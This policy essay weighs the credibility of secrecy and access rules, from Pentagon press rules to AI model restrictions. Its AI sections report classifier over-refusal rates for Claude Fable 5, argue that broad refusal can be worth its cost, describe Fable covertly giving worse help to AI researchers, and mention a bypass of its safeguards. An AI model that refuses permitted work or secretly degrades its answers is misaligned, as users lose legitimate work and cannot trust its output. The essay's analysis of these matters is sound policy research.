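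A law signed in January 2013 let the president move most commercial satellites off the munitions list, and the government did so in 2014. The ban on exporting them to China remained. No published count seems to compare illegal transfers of satellite technology before 1999, during the strict period and after 2014. Market shares would be a poor substitute for such a count, because demand for satellites slumped after the telecommunications boom ended around 2000. The government also set up a centre in 2010 to coordinate export investigations, so any fall in illegal transfers after 2014 might be due to that centre rather than the rule change.

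### The Pentagon's press rules

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon introduced new conditions for the passes that let journalists work in the building. It claimed the power to withdraw a pass merely for soliciting controlled unclassified information, which can include even a contractor's performance review. Nearly all the journalists gave up their Pentagon offices rather than sign the new conditions, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*. Fox News, where Defense Secretary Hegseth used to work, also refused.

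That was an unusually clear rejection of a secrecy rule, and it came from outlets that disagree about most things. But the rule's breadth may not have been the reason. Journalists also objected to asking permission from people they report on, and they lost their desks but not their careers by leaving, whereas an insider who refused to sign a secrecy agreement would lose his job.

Comparisons with narrower rules suggest that the breadth of the rules mattered. More than 600 journalists travelled with American forces in the 2003 invasion of Iraq after signing rules that barred them from publishing specific information, such as details of future operations. In Britain, editors have long cooperated with official requests not to publish on particular defence subjects. In 1973, when these requests were called D notices, the Home Secretary described the system as "accepted and well tried". But the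 journalists in Iraq had more to gain by signing, because it gave them access to the war, while signing at the Pentagon would only have let journalists keep the access they already had.

The New York Times sued over the policy, and a judge blocked the part that required reporters to have an escort in the Pentagon. On July 16, 2026, an appeals court suspended that order while the case continues. The panel split 2–1, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026). Singh (2026), in *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists*, described the decision as overturning the lower court, but the panel only paused a preliminary injunction (Law360, *Split DC Circ. Halts Block Of DOD Escort Rule*). The court agreed to hear the appeal quickly.

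The rules did not stop reporters from getting sensitive material. In August 2026, several senior commanders warned Hegseth against keeping troops across the Middle East for the war with Iran, in some cases through 2027, and the Washington Post published their objections. Days later, the department removed decades of classified documents from its internal Secret network, including the regular orders book where commanders recorded such disagreements. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Iran war is unpopular. Hegseth thinks more secrecy will help* called the removal retaliation.

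One leak cannot show whether the press rules made leaking more or less common, and senior officers were taking policy disputes to the newspapers long before the rules existed. The department's reaction fits the Moynihan Commission's suggestion that officials who can't stop leaks in one way will restrict information in another. Removing the documents does reduce the number of people who can leak them, and Bruce and colleagues recommended reducing access to files that people don't need. But the foundation says the orders book was an essential planning resource, so the staff who lost it would have good reason to think the restriction unreasonable, and perhaps to keep copies elsewhere.

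### Secrecy for unclassified records

The government had already tried to extend its control to unclassified information in 1986, when it proposed a category of "sensitive but unclassified" information because it worried that adversaries could assemble technical secrets from open databases. The proposal caused an outcry over government control of commercial databases, and officials quickly dropped it. According to the Moynihan Commission, many people still associated the phrase with unwarranted control afterward, so the label apparently lost legitimacy before anyone had to follow the rules attached to it.

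In June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for power to withhold controlled unclassified information from public-records requests. CBS News reported that transparency advocates feared the change would make the country's largest federal agency much harder to scrutinise. To be withheld, information would have to carry the controlled label and count as "national security information", a new term. The defense secretary would also have to decide in writing that the harm of disclosure outweighed the public interest. Since he could apply both labels himself, the Reporters Committee argued that all three conditions depended on whether he wanted the information kept secret.

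The Defense Department's proposal would also bind state and local governments, even where their own laws required disclosure. More than 40 signatories opposed it in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department's proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information* (2026), noting that the 2010 order that created the controlled label says the label should have no bearing on whether the law requires disclosure. Employees and contractors accepted the label on those terms, which the proposal would change.

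The Pentagon has repeatedly asked Congress to let it withhold some unclassified information from public records requests, arguing that information such as military tactics would help an adversary. Americans for Prosperity's *Civil Society Opposition to DOD FOIA Proposal* (2020) counted six such proposals since 2011, and the Federation of American Scientists reported another in the following year's defence bill. The federation wrote that Congress had rejected every one since 2015.

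Wider protection for unclassified records could reduce overclassification. Some officials in the 1990s classified information because they thought nothing less would protect it. Officials might stop doing this if they could rely on the label for controlled unclassified information. The Pentagon could test this by asking a sample of classifiers to mark the same documents under the old and new rules and counting how many moved down from Confidential.

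A legal power to withhold everything with the controlled label is risky because the label is already on so much harmless material. If the Pentagon's staff use it as loosely as diplomats used Limited Official Use in the 1970s, that power would strengthen a label that gives them very little information. Congress could reduce the risk by exempting a short list of subjects from disclosure, such as tactics and the weak points of military bases, instead of the whole category.

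## AI restrictions tried so far and how researchers received them

AI researchers can say in public what they think of a secrecy rule and can take their work to a rival with looser rules, whereas officials with clearances can rarely do the first and can't do the second. Researchers' reactions to the AI restrictions of the past seven years are therefore a fairly open record of whether they thought each rule was needed, although complaining is easy and may not predict what they do.

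### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a user's text with passable paragraphs. The company published a small version but withheld the full model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations.

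Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. They accused it of seeking publicity and of stopping academics from checking its results. They also warned that after a false alarm about a text generator, nobody would listen to warnings about something worse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment. It admitted that others could reproduce the model, and said it wanted to give the field time to discuss how to publish risky work.

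OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay may have prevented some misuse, but it was probably unnecessary for this model, because anyone could have used the Brown copy from August onwards and no known harm followed.

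Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would release his own copy of GPT-2, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. He didn't think the model was especially dangerous, but he thought the field needed habits of caution before someone built one that was. This is close to what Tyler means by legitimacy, since Leahy went along with a restriction he doubted GPT-2 needed, though nobody could have punished him for ignoring it.

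### An export rule that never took effect

In January 2025, its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for AI Diffusion. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* described it as a global licensing regime for advanced chips and for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open one. These exemptions were in line with the Coolidge Committee's advice not to protect what others can already get.

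The administration wanted to keep the most capable weights away from adversaries, especially China. Chip makers, cloud companies and several governments objected, but mostly to the limits on chips, which put most of the world in a second tier of buyers. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the whole rule, saying the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with the second-tier countries.

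Nobody ever had to comply with the restriction on weights, so there is no record of compliance to judge. The restriction was narrow, but it was dropped because officials had put it in the same document as a very broad one.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed a head start. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat such abilities as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

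Sceptics objected that outsiders had to take the danger on trust. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted one who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that nobody else could evaluate the model. Critics had made the same complaint about GPT-2, but this time some outsiders did test the model. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that it improved on earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

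Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was generally available, was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

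The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have just searched much harder. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the maintainers had used before.

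Anthropic's warning was therefore right about attacks, but its claim about discovery remained unproven. That is a much better record than OpenAI's with GPT-2, but the public had to wait two months for the warning to be checked, and by then Anthropic had released a more capable successor.

### How often Fable 5 turns away harmless requests

On June 9 Anthropic released that successor in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to selected partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with safeguards, went to everyone. The safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

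Anthropic said the safeguards acted in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and admitted they were "overly broad" because it had put speed and safety first. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, collected results from outside testers, who found higher rates on harder or more specialised work.

| Who measured | What they counted | Share that Fable 5 did not answer itself |
|---|---|---|
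| Anthropic | Ordinary users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These testers were not planning attacks, so nearly all the requests the classifiers caught were harmless in intent, though some may have covered dangerous subjects. Despite the low average, a virologist will run into the rule nearly every time, while most users will seldom notice it.

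A weaker model can often answer in place of a restricted one with little loss of accuracy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable scored 93 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions diverted from it, and 56 percent when the testers counted refusals as failures. Opus evidently got many of the diverted questions right. The loss is probably greater in real research, where the best model's advantage matters most. The rules also drove away at least one tester, the ARC Prize Foundation, which declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic keeps users' requests for 30 days and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

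The argument for broad classifiers is that real attackers are rare and dangerous. If one session in 10,000 comes from someone planning serious harm, and the classifiers catch every such session while diverting 5 percent of all sessions, then 499 of every 500 diverted sessions are innocent. People would stop heeding a secrecy stamp that was wrong that often, but software works the same way no matter how many false alarms it raises. Anthropic can reasonably think that giving slightly worse answers in 499 innocent sessions is worth it to stop one person who is trying to make a biological weapon.

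Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it had deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology blocked, because hostile researchers can disguise their work as medicine and real medicine sometimes requires dangerous materials. It argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone outside biology.

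The same announcement gives the best available measure of how broad the first version of the classifier was. After Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts, biology diversions fell by about 85 percent in its tests. If the new version still catches what it should, that share of the biology requests the old one diverted were ones Anthropic was now willing to let Fable answer. But Anthropic tested its own classifier, and part of the drop could be dangerous requests slipping through. Even after the change, Fable was unusable for professional biology and drug development, because the classifier still diverted virology, toxicology and molecular design requests.

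Security professionals treated the launch safeguards as a joke, according to an open letter that some of them signed that month. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Silicon Canals reported. But these remarks were about how often the safeguards acted, not whether Fable needed any.

### A hidden limit on AI research

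The sharpest criticism at launch was of a much narrower restriction. When Fable detected that a user was working on frontier language models, for example on the systems that prepare their training data, its help got worse without any notice or a switch to Opus. Anthropic had disclosed this in the long technical document released with the model, but users had no way of telling when it happened.

The backlash came within hours, and the next day Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had walked the policy back. The company kept the restriction but made it visible. In a message that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch very few harmless requests. It had chosen a hidden safeguard for that reason, and called that choice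 "the wrong tradeoff". Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category altogether.

Researchers thus objected more to a narrow hidden rule than to a broad visible one. A biologist who gets a notice knows what has happened and can use another tool. An AI researcher who got a poor answer from Fable could not tell whether the model had failed or the rule had limited its answer, so researchers had reason to doubt every answer, including those the rule hadn't affected. Anthropic's motives were also easier to suspect than in biology, because it competes with some of the people it was restricting.

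### The June 12 export controls

On June 12, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for all users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

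The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). DW reported that officials also worried that foreign militaries and spies, including Russia's and China's, could use such models to find flaws in software. Anthropic had said in April that abilities like these should not go to the public without strong safeguards. Once officials heard that the safeguards had failed, they had some reason to act first and investigate afterwards.

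Anthropic obeyed within hours and said publicly that the order was wrong. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The letter it received gave no details of the danger. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

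Security professionals, whom the order was meant to help protect, mostly took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the open letter, and Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) listed executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos among those who signed. The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, because other leading models had the same weakness. They also mocked Anthropic's safeguards as "so aggressive as to be the source of humor" (Defense One, 2026). They wanted open rule-making and time for companies to fix problems before the government stepped in.

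Katie Moussouris, who advises the Commerce Department on technology controls, read the Amazon research and wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that it showed ordinary defensive work, which no developer could stop a model from doing without making it worse at fixing bugs. She compared the order to a 2013 international agreement on "intrusion software", whose wording was so broad that it covered people reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Negotiators spent years getting exemptions for them.

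According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the only working attack in the Amazon report. Anthropic ran those tests while it was losing sales, and it had chosen to show Moussouris the report, but the government has published nothing to contradict Anthropic or Moussouris.

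The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic did not say how many more. An order about foreign access had led to a broader private restriction for all users.

The shutdown was also a natural test of whether people would move to models that no American order can recall. Moussouris expected foreign and open-weight models to match Fable's abilities within months. If many security teams switched in June and did not return to Fable in July, the controls reduced the government's influence over the people it wanted to protect. Comparing download and usage figures for open-weight models could show whether they did, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.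 Statements by angry professionals are weaker evidence, since many of them presumably went back to Fable once they could.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners at the government's request. The government had to approve each partner, and the conditions were stricter than OpenAI had expected, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The model became more widely available within weeks.

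OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and thought a short preview was the strongest path to a broad release, Fortune reported. But OpenAI added that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

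OpenAI's compliance is weak evidence that it thought the restriction was needed. It had just seen the government shut down the best models of its rival Anthropic without warning, so it could equally have complied out of fear of punishment. But it had been showing the administration its plans since before that shutdown, which suggests it saw some value in the review.

Outside experts criticised how officials made decisions more than the idea of testing models. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a testing programme the president had announced as voluntary was already compulsory in practice.

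### A testing framework that few people may read

President Trump had ordered that programme on June 2. Developers could give the government early access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release, and the tests used to measure a model's hacking ability would be classified. The administration finished the detailed framework around August 1. On August 4 it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other invited companies, and told them the framework would not be published.

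Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people at the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. The framework excludes open models, which avoids a rule nobody could enforce after release but leaves out models that anyone can download and alter. A day later, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

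Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and noted that officials were still revising the document. There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and an adversary could learn which abilities the government feared. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none "to hide how the program works".

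Some of the companies the framework was meant for had not seen it. Semafor reported industry worries that firms outside the briefings would not volunteer, because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from left and right wanted the text published and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Nobody has counted how many firms stayed away. It is hard to see how a firm could think a rule necessary without being able to read it. The secrecy also gives an advantage to the large companies that have read the framework.

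The administration had also reduced what outsiders could learn from the tests. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main AI testing unit, to pause public reports on the models it reviewed. Such reports could show researchers whether a restriction addresses a real danger, as the British institute's test of Mythos Preview did.

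Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, sued to obtain the framework on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argued that the executive branch was deciding, without any law authorizing it, which companies could release products and which customers could have them. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework takes up seven of those pages.

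The government's reasons for withholding are stronger for some records than for others. Of the 30, 28 were messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model. Officials had taken the names from companies' confidential customer lists, and a list of who holds a powerful hacking tool would be useful to thieves. To withhold the framework, officials relied partly on the exemption for national security secrets. Their letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage", which is not one of the three levels of harm in the order on classification. They had already described the framework to technology companies at a meeting.

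## How broad AI restrictions could be and stay credible

Researchers objected most strongly to the AI restrictions of 2026 when they could not see the reason for a rule or tell when it applied to them. A restriction is credible if most of the people it binds think it necessary and expect someone to enforce it. Earlier reviews of government secrecy suggest five tests of whether a restriction on AI would be credible, though no reviewer put them together as a list:

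1. The people it binds can see the reason for it, as the Coolidge Committee wanted.
2. They can in fact keep the item secret. The same committee advised against attempting the impossible, and the Seitz task force expected even tightly held secrets to last only about five years on average.
3. The set of items and people is small enough for someone to enforce the rule.
4. The restriction ends on a set date unless someone renews it, as the Moynihan Commission wanted after ten years.
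5. Someone independent can overrule it, unlike the British scheme of 1973, in which ministers would have certified their own secrets.

A restriction can fail one of these tests and still deserve support. The born-secret rule for nuclear weapons data has no expiry date, yet it was judged a great success in the CIA's 1976 study. Almost everyone can see why a bomb design should stay secret, and a thief with the design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. AI restrictions mostly lack those advantages, so they depend more on the other tests.

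The tests require estimates of how many people hold an item, how soon others would get it anyway and how much harm one leak would do. Nobody has published most of these figures, so several entries in the table are guesses.

| Item | Who holds it | How soon others would have it | Cost of one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a leading model | Perhaps a few hundred people at one company | About six months | Anyone with enough chips can run the model, permanently |
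| New data on what makes a virus more dangerous | One laboratory's team, until it publishes | Months or years, because someone must repeat the experiments | Anyone can train a model on the data, permanently |
| An unpublished training method | Hundreds to about 5,000 people | Probably months | Perhaps several months of a rival's research |
| General machine-learning research | 70,000 to several million people | Most of it is already public | Almost nothing |
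| A finding that a model is dangerous | Perhaps dozens of people at the company and its testers | Days or weeks after release | Little for the conclusion, more for working instructions |

### Model weights

Weights come closest to passing all five tests. They are a large file that a company can keep on a few machines while logging everyone who opens it. RAND noted in a report on protecting AI secrets that companies can centralise and secure weights, while the insights behind them are spread out. If 300 people have access and each has the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of leaking used earlier, the chance of a leak in a year is about 3 percent.

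Theft is a bigger worry. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) thought company security was unlikely to withstand attacks by well-resourced states. A restriction on weights could therefore work against careless staff and ordinary criminals but fail against a foreign intelligence service.

Secrecy protects only a short lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An expiry date would therefore give up little protection. A restriction could end when anyone can download an equally capable model, much as under the Biden administration's abandoned rule. Or it could last six months unless renewed, so that officials would not have to decide which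 models are equally capable.

The reason for a restriction is harder to show to the people who would lose most from it. Companies that sell access to closed models already keep their weights secret for commercial reasons, so a legal ban on publishing weights would change little for them. Developers who publish their weights, and academics who depend on those models, would have to give up their way of working. They will reasonably want evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

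American law may give people who publish model weights less protection than people who publish research. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, concluded that the constitutional right to free speech probably does not cover weights, because they give instructions to a machine and do not communicate ideas between people. If a court treated a licensing scheme as a limit on speech, the scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts and a requirement that the government justify any refusal.

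Congress should require all four even if the courts don't, because together they meet the test of independent review. The June 2026 order against Anthropic gave no details of the danger, which left the company with little to contest.

### Biological data

The most carefully designed proposal concerns data about viruses. Developers have tried to make biological AI models safer by leaving this data out of training. This partly worked for ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which models genomes, since both did worse on tasks involving viruses.

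But others can later train the model on the excluded data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which some of its authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. The model got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that filtering the training data is not enough to stop people from adapting a model for harmful purposes. Filtering an open model's training data therefore works only if its users can't get the excluded data.

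Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting biological data into five levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Levels 2 and 3 cover data on how viruses spread and cause disease, first in animals and then in humans. Level 4 covers variants that are more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than known natural strains. At the top two levels, scientists would mostly run their code inside a secure facility, and only checked results could leave.

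The proposal does well on several of the tests. It applies only to newly created data, so nobody would have to retrieve what is already public. An independent board would write the rules, and researchers would be guaranteed decisions on a set timetable and could appeal to a neutral body. Bloomfield and colleagues included these safeguards because the committees that control access to human genetic data at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, can take months to decide. Scientists have complained that some of the committees' decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible.

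Many researchers seem to accept the reason for the rule. Iraola Iribarren (2026) reported that more than 100 had called for safeguards on high-risk datasets. But people who sign such letters are self-selected, and some study policy rather than viruses. A survey of the laboratories that produce data at the top levels would be better evidence.

The rule is also broader than its supporters suggest. They say that only a narrow band of data needs protection, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Level 4 is that narrow, but Level 1 would include sequences that veterinary and crop scientists produce routinely. These scientists would have to apply for access to each other's new data and have their use logged, because of a risk that few of them would recognise in their own work. Dropping Level 1 would make the rule easier to respect.

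It might also make the rule less effective. The scheme assumes that AI models need measurements of what a virus does as well as its genetic sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will grow, and that the levels would need revising if this worked in general. Officials would then have to choose between restricting sequences, a large share of which are already public, and accepting that the scheme doesn't do much.

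*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, raised the objection that the levels might have covered much of the early data on the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak, but people may not recognize one in its first weeks. A rule that always exempted samples from sick patients would close that gap, but it would leave some dangerous natural strains unrestricted.

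Data controls could also let AI companies relax other restrictions. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests how well models refuse dangerous biological requests, describes a choice between refusing broad categories of biology requests and allowing more of them at the risk of misuse. If a model has never learned the most dangerous material, and users can't supply it, the developer has less need for the broad refusals that made Fable 5 useless to virologists.

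### Training methods

A training method can be a single idea that an engineer could explain over lunch. Scher expected knowledge of such methods to spread even if companies stopped publishing, because the open research community is perhaps only several months behind the leading companies.

Many more people also know the methods than need access to a file of weights. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in technical reports on six leading models. Allowing for companies that do not publish such lists, they estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to progress. If all 5,000 knew a method and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be 39 percent.

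Others may be able to develop restricted AI methods themselves, without a leak. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing power needed to develop each of 36 improvements used in training two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost around $250,000 in mid-2025, an amount a university department could afford.

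Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, not failed attempts, so discovery actually took more computing than he estimated. The computing used to develop these improvements was growing by about two and a half times a year. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which would be more than most universities could get but not more than large companies or governments could.

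A leaked method could still be valuable. The computing needed to train a model to a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a method that halves the computing needed is worth seven or eight months of ordinary progress to a rival that lacks it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, which was worth almost two years of progress. But discoveries that large are rare, and officials can't classify one until they recognise its importance.

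Mark and Scher considered whether the United States could classify AI research as it classifies nuclear research, including work by companies and universities. They thought classification a sound policy for restricting dangerous AI, but found four serious legal obstacles:

- The Constitution probably protects research and the algorithms that researchers write. In the 1990s, a court agreed with the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein that export rules on his encryption software restricted his speech, though that ruling does not bind other courts.
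- A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops speech before it happens. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for doing this on the basis of speculative risks, even existential ones.
- No agency has the power to classify AI research in general, so Congress would have to pass a law that clearly grants it.
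- Ordinary rule-making is slow. White House reviews and public comments can take seven or eight months, which is longer than the estimated American lead over China.

Mark and Scher would have Congress exempt the agency from most of these procedures. This would speed up rulemaking but make the rules less credible, because the comment period is when researchers learn the reasons for a rule and can object to it. An exemption might be acceptable for a temporary rule that must go through public comment before renewal.

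The nuclear precedent is fairly weak because courts have barely tested it. Only one court has ruled directly on the born-secret doctrine. In 1979, a federal judge stopped The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject, so the Supreme Court never considered it.

That doctrine may already apply to a small part of AI. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argues that the Atomic Energy Act may well cover AI models that handle nuclear weapons information, because the Act protects such information whoever creates it. This would probably be the easiest kind of classified AI research to defend, since the subject is narrow and the reason for secrecy is obvious.

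Scientists have sometimes kept research secret without any law. Mark and Scher recount how physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld several papers from publication in 1940, including one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the measurement themselves, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The physicists were a small group who could all see the danger, and they were lucky that their rivals made a mistake. AI companies cannot count on a rival making a similar mistake when it can test an idea on eight chips.

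Classifying training methods would therefore fail most of the tests. Companies already protect their methods as trade secrets, and their employees accept this as a normal condition of a well-paid job. The government could require better security at the few companies with the most advanced methods, without making researchers elsewhere keep their own discoveries secret.

### General machine-learning research

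A restriction on machine-learning research in general would bind far more people. Scher and colleagues estimated that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and at least several million have basic technical knowledge of AI. They still want to stop some machine-learning research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) would probably lead to human extinction.

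Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on computing power cannot work without it. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and put all but the smallest groups of AI chips under monitoring. Someone with 16 H100 chips, the most the draft allows outside monitored sites, would need about two years to reach that limit. But if training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, after four years a model of the same ability would need only about an eightieth of the computing, and the same 16 chips could train it in nine days. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if possible.

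The draft tries to be narrow by restricting only research that would materially advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and it encourages work on applications such as drug discovery. But the restricted list includes better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips, all of which are central concerns of the field.

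How much a restriction covers depends heavily on its wording. *Article VIII*, a version of the draft on the book website If Anyone Builds It, restricts improvements to the "efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use" and all research into computer AI other than machine learning. These restrictions could cover making a chatbot cheaper to run or an academic's work on older, rule-based AI.

Most researchers would have to believe in the danger for either version to be credible. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. That is short of a majority, though opinion may have shifted since then, and some people would support a ban at lower odds while others who fear extinction would still oppose one.

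Enforcing the ban would depend on researchers' willingness to report violations. Scher compared 28 ways of checking compliance, including code reviews, interviews, polygraphs and sting operations, and concluded that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be best for finding secret projects. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. Some people would report a colleague for money, but many would do so only if they thought the research was dangerous. If researchers come to regard the ban as absurd, governments will lose many potential whistleblowers.

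Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, which would give scientists another reason to resist.

The draft does poorly on the remaining tests. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have worked out how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. Researchers could ask for changes to the list of restricted work, but the body that drew up the list would decide on their requests. An outside panel of scientists and a requirement to renew each item every two years would help, though an agreement that must be renewed could lapse when it is most needed.

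### Findings about model dangers

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposed a graded system for sharing and protecting evidence that a model is dangerous. They would break each dangerous capability into the simpler abilities that come before it, and sort these into zones by how close they are to an unacceptable level of risk. As soon as a company's own tests found one of these abilities, the company would tell its government's AI safety institute, before releasing the model. The institutes would protect the information more strictly as the danger grew, classifying it if necessary, and share it with their counterparts abroad.

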